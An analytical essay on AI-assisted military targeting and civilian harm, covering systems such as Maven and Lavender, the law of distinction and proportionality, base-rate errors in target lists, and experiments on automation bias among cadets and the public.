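# Civilian harm from AI-assisted targeting, and the place of civil society in decisions on military AI

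## How AI enters the planning of an attack and what the law owes civilians

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance data for possible targets, rank those targets and help choose a weapon. Most of this software only advises the people who plan or approve attacks, and an officer decides whether to attack. Such software is usually called an AI decision-support system. Its makers and users value it chiefly for its speed.

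The side that has the software benefits from its speed and can strike before a missile launcher moves, with fewer analysts. When the software or the person reading its output is wrong, the harm falls largely on people who live near the target. They had no part in the choice to use the software and may never learn that it was used. Whether those people, or organisations acting for them, should have a say in how armies adopt such tools is a political question, but a good answer depends on where in an attack the software is used, how its errors harm civilians, and who is responsible for those errors.

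### One attack, step by step

The targeting cycle, or "kill chain" in soldiers' slang, runs from finding a possible target to judging the result of an attack. National doctrines divide it differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) reduces it to four phases: setting goals, choosing targets and means, carrying out the attack, and assessing it. The paper adds that these phases overlap, so a decision to use force can begin to form well before the phase in which anyone fires. Airwars, which records civilian deaths in war, divides the cycle more finely in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of one army's attack on a town in a neighbouring country. Airwars wrote the story to show what can go wrong, and nearly every weak point in it fails in the same direction. The story is therefore useful for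 understanding where the software is used, but not for estimating how often such failures happen.

Planning an attack starts with data from satellites, drones and radars that watch a region around the clock, and from phone records and social media posts. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a paper by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. Because no staff could read all the data, software goes through it first and flags whatever looks unusual. In the Airwars story, it flags twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks have been coming and going.

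The army then narrows its surveillance to that building, drawing a digital boundary round it and using software to log every phone that crosses. One phone sends a text message in a regional dialect. The analyst on shift cannot read it and the duty translator is away, so the analyst has only a machine translation. It contains the words "launching soon", which trigger an emergency procedure.

The army must next identify the phone's user and decide whether that person is a fighter. Telecoms records link the phone to a 30-year-old man named Christo. The army already uses call records, social media and face-recognition cameras to score residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy force, and it treats a score of seven or more as membership. Christo has a seven. An analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating. About 30% of Christo's Facebook connections are enemy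 personnel, he has made six calls to such people in two weeks, and cameras have recorded him near one of their bases three times. A soldier would leave this trail, but so would a soldier's brother or the man who delivers bread to the barracks. The analyst confirms the rating without looking at the remaining evidence.

Selection is the choice of what to hit, when, and with which weapon. In a hypothetical case, a drone's camera shows four people loading trucks. Software labels the load as boxes or crates, and labels the people as males of military age based on their size and gait. The analyst infers that the load is weapons and recommends an urgent strike. Real systems can also help choose the weapon. In the US demonstrations that CSIS describes, the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other means within reach, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Some armed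 forces also use computers to estimate how many bystanders an attack will kill.

People still approve attacks. In the US military, the commander is responsible for the decision and lawyers attached to the command advise on it, Lyngaas reports for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. The software sends the request up the chain of command with the imagery behind it. An approver who sees only what the software shows has no independent view of the area, and automation bias (relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants) can then lead them to order an attack on a wrongly labelled target.

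An aircrew or artillery unit usually carries out the strike, and AI can help track the target. Blanchard and Bruun mention an Israeli program, "Where's Daddy?", that reportedly uses phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person is at a given place. In the last step, assessment, AI can help judge the damage, but people decide what to look for. If they check only whether the building fell, they will have no record of who was inside.

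### Four kinds of software, and where autonomous weapons begin

That story involves at least four different technologies. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that the term "AI" covers so many kinds of system that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. The differences matter for civilians because they determine whether anyone can catch a mistake.

Image recognition software labels objects in pictures and video, and it makes errors. US soldiers testing one such system noticed that it performed worse when the weather changed. But an analyst can at least look at the same picture and see that an object labelled a tank is a tractor. Other systems score people, using records of their behaviour to estimate how likely each person is to belong to an armed group. An analyst cannot check a score by looking at it, and would have to know the person or find evidence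 outside those records.

Data fusion combines reports from many sensors into one map or file. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's main AI programme, recalled that before such tools his people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. But users of the combined file can no longer see how the reports were joined. If Christo had sold his phone last month, the file would still name him, with no sign that the link was out of date. Language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text, translate messages, summarise reports and answer questions in plain language. They also misread dialect and can invent information. When several such systems feed one decision, an error in one can spread to the others, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*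 (2025).

Commanders used computer aids long before AI. Traditional systems follow fixed rules and return the same answer to the same input, while newer ones learn patterns from data, often in ways their users cannot trace. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) caution in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that the word "support" presumes the software helps the person deciding, when it sometimes appears to weaken that person's role.

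An autonomous weapon differs, at least on paper, from a system that advises a person. Once someone activates it, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some definitions include landmines. If such a weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, the attack follows unless something stops it. Blanchard and Bruun point out that when an advisory system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The safeguard in an advisory system is therefore a person who is able to doubt it. But the same equipment can work either way. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages on its own. An advisory system may, in practice, come close to the second mode if its operator has three minutes to decide and is in the habit of approving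 its recommendations.

### Maven, Gospel and Lavender

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to label drone footage automatically. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main industry partner. The project's best-known product, the Maven Smart System, gathers data from many sources (179 at the US command for the Middle East in 2024) on a single map, marks possible targets and lets the user order a strike from the same screen. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Palantir says that the software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax (*Pentagon to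 Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026).

Israel's best-known AI targeting systems are Gospel and Lavender. According to press reports, Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender rates individual people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

Israel's defenders and its critics disagree about how much influence such systems have over targeting decisions. An article in *JUSTICE*, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, describes them as confined to gathering intelligence early in a target's "life cycle", before corroboration and legal review. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that the reported uses extend to identifying, selecting and nominating targets. The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because software used only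 at the early stage still determines whose files the reviewers open. Reviewers can remove a name from the list, but they will not notice a better target who was never on it. In practice, the two sides disagree about how thorough the later review is, which the written procedure cannot show.

### The claims for speed

Almost every account of Maven repeats a staffing comparison from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). The paper reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had a staff of over 2,000. Probasco interviewed members of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and watched one of their exercises. The comparison is therefore between exercises, which end with live rounds fired at practice targets, and a real war. Probasco also left out the details of the system because it was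 in operational use, so an outsider cannot check what "matched" means.

The other number comes from combat, where CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran war, ten times what had been possible before. General Michael Kurilla, who earlier led the command responsible, says the command built a system able to handle over 1,000 targets every day. The Pentagon's chief AI officer puts the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. There is no good reason to doubt that the pace was very high, but it is less clear how much of it to credit to software, since a first-day total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready and on target lists drawn up in advance.

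The Army aims to go further, to 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people divided these decisions among themselves, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of analytical rigour. That may be true, but these figures measure output and don't include how many targets were misidentified.

### What the law requires

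International humanitarian law, the rules for armed conflict, protects civilians during attacks mainly through three duties. Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects. A pilot may bomb an army truck full of shells but not the bakery van behind it. Proportionality forbids attacking a military target if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A single fuel lorry is a lawful target, but destroying one parked beneath a full block of flats would very likely break this rule. No formula determines when harm is excessive, so a commander has to judge each case. Precaution is the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, for example by checking that the photograph of a warehouse is recent and waiting until the day shift has gone home.

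None of these duties mentions AI. The ICRC, which states have mandated through the Geneva Conventions to protect people in war, holds that the law does not explicitly prohibit or regulate military AI but constrains every use of it, and that a human being must judge whether an attack is lawful. Lyngaas likewise found no explicit legal limit on where in the kill chain a military may use AI. US policy does not set one either. A 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify what is appropriate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth assured the Senate that "humans make decisions", but this could also be true of the three-minute review in the Airwars story.

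The hardest legal question in that review is whether it was feasible to wait for the translator. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that an army that deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot then plead lack of time. A commander might reply that trucks drive away and that the rockets on them kill people too. Both points can be valid, and much depends on what causes the time pressure. The Human Rights Watch argument seems right when the attacker creates that pressure by setting a quota of decisions per hour, whereas a departing convoy imposes a deadline the attacker did not choose. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, told CNN that after a mistaken strike, investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any AI output. They face that question over the school in Minab, Iran, where a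 US strike in February 2026 killed at least 157 people, according to Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*.

The duty of precautions can also support using the software. The ICRC suggests tools that track where civilians are and warn troops of their presence, recognise protective emblems such as the red cross, or help planners choose a less destructive weapon. If an army had such a tool and it worked, not using it would be hard to defend.

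### Civilian harm and the people who speak about it

Civilian harm means the death, injury and damage that civilians suffer from an attack, whether directly or indirectly. Direct harm comes from the attack itself, as when a blast kills a family or destroys their house. It can result from misidentification, when the attacker mistakes a civilian person or place for a military target, or be incidental, when the target is military but civilians are nearby. Indirect harm comes later. For example, a strike may cut power to water pumps, and people may then fall ill in areas that were not bombed. A targeting display that shows people and buildings may contain no information about the pumps.

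Civil society means organisations independent of governments and companies, such as rights groups, casualty recorders and community associations. In 2024 the UN General Assembly asked for views on military AI from states, international organisations and civil society, as the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) notes in presenting its own reply. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) describes itself in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025) as a civil society organisation of experts in fields from robotics to international law. Affected communities are the people who live or have lived where the attacks take place. A residents' association in a bombed town belongs to both groups. A committee of experts can know a great deal about target recognition even if none of its members has lived where it is used. Christo's neighbours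 could tell an analyst what the trucks were doing at the community centre without knowing that software had flagged them.

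## How errors and volume become civilian deaths

Christo's score of seven gave the analyst less information than it seemed to. The probability that a flagged person is a fighter depends on both the software's accuracy and the share of fighters among the people it screens. When fighters are rare, even an accurate system flags many civilians. This follows from simple arithmetic, though the arithmetic can't establish how well any real army performs.

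### When fighters are rare

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 (3%) are fighters. Its software correctly flags 90% of the fighters and clears 98% of the civilians. It therefore flags 27,000 fighters and 19,400 civilians (2% of 970,000). Of the 46,400 people on the resulting list, about 42% are civilians.

The software has not malfunctioned, and its maker could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 2%, because it flags only 2% of civilians. But 42% of the people on the list are civilians, and a reviewer working through the list needs that figure. Writers on military AI use "rate of false positives" for both, so the term is unclear unless they say whether they mean a percentage of all civilians or of the people listed.

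In general, the share of people on a list who really are fighters is bs / [bs + (1 − b)q], where b is the share of fighters in the population (the base rate), s the share of fighters the software finds, and q the share of civilians it wrongly flags. If only 0.3% of the people in the example were fighters, 88% of the list would be wrong, compared with about 5% if 30% were fighters. The list will therefore contain a far smaller share of civilians if an army runs the software only on people whom other intelligence already implicates than if it runs it on everybody. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which applies this reasoning to surveillance in general, calls the high error rate at a low base rate the base-rate trap. According to press reports, Lavender scored most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with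 AI Decision Support Systems*, uses those reports as an illustration without vouching for them.

European border authorities face the same problem when they screen air passengers. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) points out that even extremely accurate mass screening is bound to flag many innocent travellers. The EU's highest court allowed the screening partly because people review the results.

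A reviewer who caught half of the wrongly flagged civilians and never rejected a real fighter would still leave 9,700 civilians among 36,700 names, or 26% of the list. Catching half may be optimistic if the reviewer sees only the records that the software used, and Wolf doubts that military operations allow enough time for anyone to retrace how a complex system reached its result. How many of the 9,700 are in danger depends on what the army does between listing a person and bombing them.

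### More attacks, each of them safer

The number of attacks matters as much as their accuracy. Expected civilian deaths, D, are

D = n[pm + (1 − p)c]

where n is the number of attacks, p the chance that the target is really civilian, m the average number of people killed when it is, and c the average number of bystanders killed in an attack on a real military target. The table uses invented numbers again, with m set at 4 throughout.

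| Case | Attacks (n) | Misidentified (p) | Bystanders killed per correct attack (c) | Deaths from misidentification | Incidental deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | 100 | 10% | 1.0 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| New software, more attacks | 300 | 5% | 0.8 | 60 | 228 | 288 |
| New software, same number of attacks | 100 | 5% | 0.8 | 20 | 76 | 96 |

With the new software, an average attack kills 0.96 civilians instead of 1.3, a fall of about a quarter. But if the army also attacks three times as often, more than twice as many civilians die. Total deaths exceed their old level once the army makes more than about 135 attacks for every 100 it made before. Even if every attack hit the right target, 300 attacks would still kill 240 bystanders, compared with 130 civilians killed in the original 100 attacks.

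The army in the second row could honestly report that its strikes had become safer. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) recommends tracking the number of civilians harmed as well as the rate, which it defines as the share of strikes that harm any civilians. The rate is a good early warning of carelessness, but it is a poor measure of how much a town has suffered. Lewis and Ilachinski work at CNA, an American research organisation that advised the international force in Afghanistan. In January 2011 CNA noticed that the rate was getting worse for several types of operation and warned the headquarters. The headquarters changed its methods, and both the rate and the number of civilians harmed came back down.

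Defenders of rapid targeting can reply that some of the extra attacks replace ones the army would have made anyway by cruder means, and that others may end the war sooner. Either effect could reverse the result. If the older attacks would have kept killing 1.3 civilians each, the new software saves civilian lives when at least 122 of the 200 additional attacks, or about six in ten, replace an older one. If the figures in the table are monthly totals, shortening the war saves civilian lives only if a war that would have lasted ten months ends within four and a half.

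These conditions are hard to meet, but not absurd. A strike on a rocket launcher may well replace an artillery barrage, and it may save civilians on the attacker's own side, whom the formula leaves out. But an army presumably attacks its most important targets first, so the two-hundredth extra attack probably does less to shorten the war than the tenth. Civilian deaths can also lengthen a war by creating grievances, which CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* gives as a practical reason to avoid them. Anyone who relies on this reply needs evidence of what the army would have done without the software, which a count of strikes doesn't provide.

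The variables n and p are not independent. Wolf notes that if reviewers take longer over each proposed target, the same staff can process fewer. Conversely, an army that triples its attacks without hiring reviewers cuts the time for each check by two-thirds and may lose the accuracy it gained from the software.

### How a civilian comes to look like a target

Lewis and Ilachinski report that in about half of the incidents in which American forces killed civilians in Afghanistan, the soldiers had attacked the civilians themselves, believing them to be the enemy. American forces had long assumed that the victims were near a real target. A more accurate bomb does not protect a family that the pilot has mistaken for fighters. Misidentification was already common before the present generation of AI, and software can repeat the old errors faster as well as add new ones.

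Some errors come from outdated or missing records. Before a planned attack, staff usually study images of the site and estimate how many civilians will die. If the attack comes weeks later, families may have moved in, and Lewis and Ilachinski found no standard procedure for checking whether anything had changed. An outdated record is also a suspected cause of the strike on the school in Minab. Missing records are harder to notice, because a blank space on a digital map may mean either that there is no clinic there or that nobody has entered it. CNA describes the civilian environment as a blind spot in targeting, because armies collect intelligence mainly about threats, and their information on clinics, aid offices and water plants is often wrong or incomplete. It cites the 2015 American attack on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, as a case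 in which this focus on threats led to misidentification.

An army can also attach correct information to the wrong person, an error Lewis and Ilachinski call a misassociation. A drone crew may follow a fighter's car through traffic, lose it behind a building and start following a similar car on the other side. The army then treats what it knows about the fighter as evidence against the stranger in the second car.

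The assumption that men of fighting age are fighters also leads to civilian deaths. According to the press reports that Wolf discusses, the only check on a target proposed by Lavender was whether the person was male, since the armed groups had no known female operatives. This check catches some mistakes, because a woman on the list is almost certainly there in error, but it doesn't protect civilian men. If the invented population of 1,000,000 includes 250,000 men of fighting age, and all 30,000 fighters are among them, then 88% of those men are civilians. The assumption also makes mistakes harder to detect, because an army that records every dead man as a fighter will seldom find that a man it killed was a civilian.

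Scores based on contacts and movements are more sophisticated but rest on a similar inference. Wolf distinguishes between the fact that makes someone a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, and a proxy, which is a trait that tends to go with that fact. A uniform is a good proxy. When fighters don't wear uniforms, software has to combine many weak proxies. Reported examples from Gaza include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house frequently. In Wolf's illustration, someone with all ten of a set of weak traits has a 90% probability of being a fighter, and someone with eight of them has a 70% probability.

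Such figures hold only as long as the traits distinguish fighters from civilians as well as they did when the army collected its data. Bombing drives families to new addresses, and people who have lost a phone borrow or buy another. Six months into a war, a trait that once marked out fighters may also fit many civilians. Wood and colleagues list this brittleness and biased data among the problems that can lead to mistaken strikes. Wolf gives an example of the bias. If the known fighters in the training data mostly belong to one ethnic group and the civilians to another, software may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign that someone is a fighter, and will then flag civilians wherever the first group lives.

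Even a correct name on the list can lead to the wrong house. An army that lists people from their data trail must still find them, often by tracking a phone, and that step can fail separately. If (again with invented numbers) the listing is right 90% of the time and the location 95% of the time, both are right in fewer than 86% of cases. Wolf raises the question of location errors for "Where's Daddy?". A false alert that a listed man had come home would send a bomb to the house while his family was there without him.

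### Who sets the threshold, and what the law asks of them

Somebody has to decide how high a score puts a person on the target list. Suppose the army in the first example sets a stricter threshold, so that its software finds only 50% of the fighters but clears 99.9% of the civilians. The list shrinks to 15,000 fighters and 970 civilians, so only 6% of the people on it are civilians. It now has 12,000 fewer fighters and 18,430 fewer civilians than before, and no statistical rule determines whether that is a good exchange. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* shows that in surveillance systems that count matching traits, requiring more matches cuts false positives very quickly at first, but beyond some point the system also begins to miss the people it is meant to find.

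The officers who choose the threshold are likely to worry much more about missing a fighter than about wrongly including a civilian, because the fighter may kill their own soldiers or fire a rocket at their own towns, while the civilian lives on the other side. This will probably lead them to set the threshold lower, even if they bear no malice.

The law does limit their choice. Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and legal writers have mostly applied this duty to the person who approves the strike. Wolf's main contribution is to extend it to all earlier decisions, including whether to use software at all and the choice of traits, threshold and method of finding the person. Otherwise, he argues, an army could carefully establish that a factory is a lawful target, then order its pilots to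 fly so high that they bomb the similar factory next door. NATO made an error of this sort during the Kosovo war when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for a different building.

On Wolf's reading, a possible precaution is feasible only when the civilian lives it would save outweigh the military disadvantage in time, staff or missed targets. An army therefore first has to find out how often its software is wrong. If two in ten of the people it flags are civilians, a slower version that halves the error is worth a considerable delay, but the same delay may not be required if the figure is already one in a hundred. If the error rate is extremely high and reviewers fail to correct the errors, the whole method could be an indiscriminate attack, which is unlawful whatever the military disadvantage of avoiding it.

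The argument for covering every stage is convincing, since a mistake at any of them can lead to a civilian's death, but in practice it relies on numbers that armies may not have. To learn its true error rate, an army has to establish independently who the flagged people were, which is difficult in peacetime and harder after a strike. Human Rights Watch warns that armies are using these systems before anyone has tested them properly, and that tests and simulations give only a partial picture of how they fail. Wolf also does not specify how to weigh civilian deaths against missed fighters. The army, which bears the military consequences of missing fighters, makes that judgment, at least until a court or an investigator examines the case.

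### When a judgement becomes a calculation

Wolf wants commanders to quantify both sides of the trade-off. Dorsey (2026), in *The Erosion of Human(e) Judgement in Targeting?*, sees a danger in doing this when judging proportionality. There is no common unit for a dead child and a destroyed missile launcher, so weighing them takes experience and legal and moral reasoning. Dorsey fears that software that quantifies the harm will gradually replace that judgement.

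Dorsey traces this preference for measurable things back to the Vietnam War, when the US military scored villages by enemy presence and government control. The scores looked scientific but rested on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports. In later wars, American commanders needed a superior's approval for any attack expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. This cut-off was never meant to define what was lawful, but such a number can act as an anchor, pulling later judgements towards it. If a commander can approve up to ten expected deaths without asking a superior, an attack expected to kill nine can begin to look routine. The Pentagon had dropped these cut-offs from its doctrine by 2018, though she holds that they still influence allied practice.

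She argues that AI strengthens the habit because it produces more estimates, faster, and makes them seem objective. The estimates often leave out what is hard to measure, such as secondary explosions. They can also disrupt the order of reasoning the law expects, in which a commander first takes precautions to avoid harm and then judges whether the unavoidable harm is proportionate. A commander who starts with an acceptable number of civilian deaths has less reason to ask whether waiting until evening would avoid them all. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, similarly argues that AI is making the open-ended rules of targeting more mechanical.

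Part of Dorsey's argument is a psychological claim that needs testing. People can trust a machine too much, but they can also reject good advice, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) treats both as core problems for military AI. It is also unclear whether commanders judge better without numbers. If a planner records an estimate that an attack will kill six people and it kills twenty, an investigator can see that something was wrong, but an investigator can't check a planner's intuition in this way. Dorsey accepts this. She objects to letting the estimate alone decide whether an attack goes ahead, and she recommends comparing estimates with results after each attack and building pauses for legal judgement into the procedure.

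Her argument and Wolf's are easier to reconcile than they look. It makes sense to ask how often a method is wrong about whether a man belongs to an armed group, because membership is a question of fact. But improving a model's accuracy doesn't settle the value judgment of whether killing him is worth the lives of his neighbours.

### Harm that travels through power and water networks

The formula for D leaves out indirect harm. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis (2025) count displacement, psychological trauma and the loss of water, electricity and health care as indirect harm in *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute. A 2022 political declaration, endorsed by 88 states as of October 2025, commits governments to collect and share data on both direct and indirect harm. Lewis and Ilachinski found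 that armies often fail to consider how a strike will affect power and water supplies.

AI could help commanders foresee harm to civilians. Geairon's *Deciding under algorithms* gives the example of an electrical substation that serves a military site as well as homes, hospitals and pumping stations. Without a model, a commander knows only that striking it will cause a blackout of uncertain length. Software like that used by civilian grid operators could estimate how long the blackout would last and which hospitals would lose power. With those estimates available, a commander would find it difficult to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

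A model can also make harm harder to see. Data from war zones often omit improvised repairs and informal aid routes, so a planner who trusts the model may not realise that an attack will close one of those routes. Some effects cannot be measured. Geairon points out that a strike beside a school can stop lessons for months and take away a shelter and meeting place, none of which appears in an estimate of blast damage.

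Volume makes this worse because attacks can together cause harm that none of them would cause alone. Suppose a hospital can draw power from either of two substations. Separate assessments will correctly show that the hospital keeps its electricity if either substation is attacked, but the hospital loses power if both are. The more targets an army strikes in a week, the more often such combinations will arise, so a system that assesses attacks one at a time will underestimate the harm most when attacks are most frequent.

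### What the same software could do for civilians

People make serious mistakes without AI, many of a kind that software is good at catching. Poor video contributed to the mistaken US drone strike that killed civilians in Kabul in August 2021, according to an Air Force inspector general's finding cited in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025). CNA studied more than 2,000 incidents over 20 years, identified 12 pathways to civilian harm, and concluded that AI could at least partly reduce every one of them.

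Drone operators often zoom in on the target just before they fire, which is when a passer-by is easiest to miss. One proposal is for software that keeps watching the wider scene and raises an alarm. Other software could compare this morning's image of a building with the one planners used last month and point out new cars in the yard, or warn a crew that they are now following a different vehicle. Many military sensors work in infrared, where a red cross on a hospital roof may barely show. Australian forces have already run field experiments with software that recognises protective symbols. The same techniques could help to identify a school from its playground and the daily arrival of children. If a model of local life shows that a street fills up at nine, software could suggest attacking at four in the morning or using a smaller weapon. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) adds that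 general-purpose models could fill gaps in what human analysts notice, provided that they supplement the analysts rather than replace them.

Supporters of tools of this kind could put more emphasis on the fact that a false report of a civilian near the target usually leads to a delay or a missed strike, whereas wrongly labeling a civilian as a fighter can kill. Even a mediocre detector can therefore be worth having, as long as its users don't treat the lack of a warning as proof that the street is empty. As Wolf acknowledges, software also need not, in principle, misidentify more people than soldiers do. In the third row of the table, where the number of attacks stays the same, better software saves 34 of 130 lives.

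That result depends on the army making no more attacks than before. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew in no hurry who saw two figures digging in a road, apparently planting a bomb. The crew moved to look from another angle and saw that the figures were children. Software that saves an hour of analysis gives a commander time for a second look, or time to attack something else. How armies use that time is an empirical question, as is whether operators heed an alarm that has already been wrong several times that day.

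The case for protective AI also depends on armies wanting it. Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that they saw no militaries seeking to field equipment for its value in protecting civilians. Armies bought even precision-guided weapons to hit military targets more effectively, though they often cite these weapons as a humanitarian advance.

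## Controlled tests of operators and of targeting software

The calculations so far use an assumed rate at which reviewers catch the software's mistakes. Experimenters have tried to measure this rate by asking people to identify a target, giving them advice that is sometimes wrong, and letting them change their answer. Few of these experiments concern military decisions, and even fewer involve soldiers.

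### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin say their paper *What is Human in Judgment?* provides the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

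The public's answers came from an identical experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran on 9,000 adults in 2022 and published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In that experiment, automation bias varied with knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had to decide whether it belonged to their own side or to the enemy. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively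 tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Kahn and colleagues based their main results on AI advice in the five easier rounds, where anyone could work out the answer by comparing the picture with a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. But the AI was wrong in only about half of the trials, and a reviewer is there to catch those errors. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for a cadet and 18.2% for a member of the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

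The paper also reports algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice, in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's, and concludes that people are much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The trial counts cast doubt on this conclusion. The paper counts people as following advice only if they switched to it, so someone who was right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed seems to count as having rejected the advice. The cadets' 229 recorded rejections come from 516 trials, and the AI was right in roughly 258 of those. If all 229 had been real disagreements with a correct AI, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in almost nine out of ten of the trials where the AI was right, yet they had scored 77% in practice. The true rate of aversion is probably far lower, and Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate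 distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The same way of counting may hide an error that matters more to civilians. If a cadet was wrong at first and the AI wrongly agreed, the cadet would count as having rejected bad advice. In an actual review, an analyst who already suspects a man and then sees a high score has no disagreement to resolve. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software gave no warning.

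Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but the paper does not present this as proven. The public had scored only 52% in practice, barely better than chance, and people who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. But the gap between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in between.

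The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well-tested as for one described as still in training, while the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The habit is sensible, but it leaves an officer dependent on whoever writes the label. In this experiment, the "well-tested" adviser was right no more often than the other one.

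### Random advice about whom to kill

Two earlier experiments found far heavier reliance. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Each participant saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each picture marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had shown. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The experimenters had reminded everyone that a mistake could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but no one told the participants that it agreed or disagreed at random.

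When the robot disagreed, people in the laboratory reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and people online in 67.3%. Accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, which is worse than guessing. The robot's advice was random and right half the time overall, but when it contradicted people who were right 65% of the time, it was wrong 65% of the time, so participants would have done better to ignore it.

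Participants who changed their answer when the robot disagreed had been less sure of it than those who kept theirs (about 50 against 66 on a scale of 100), so they were not simply careless. Participants were also less willing to reverse a judgement that they were looking at civilians than a judgement that they were looking at enemies, which would give civilians some protection if the same held in war. The robot's appearance made little difference, as online participants reversed their judgement in 67.9% of cases when a humanoid robot disagreed and in 65.1% when a machine that only displayed text did. Military software has no humanlike form either, so the use of a humanlike robot is not a good reason to dismiss the result.

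A better objection is that deferring was reasonable. The participants had a fading memory of a picture and believed the robot was better at the task than they were. Holbrook and colleagues also say they did not design the task to model real targeting procedures. Still, the participants got no feedback on whether they or the robot had been right, and after a dozen rounds most were still following its useless advice. Someone who approves air strikes may get equally little feedback.

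### Why the results differ, and what better software changes

Part of the gap between the experiments arises because they counted different cases. Holbrook and colleagues looked only at cases in which the machine contradicted the person, whereas Kahn and colleagues also included cases in which the two agreed. The quality of the advice explains little, since it was right about half the time in both experiments. Time pressure doesn't explain the gap either. The cadets had seconds to decide, while Holbrook's participants had no time limit.

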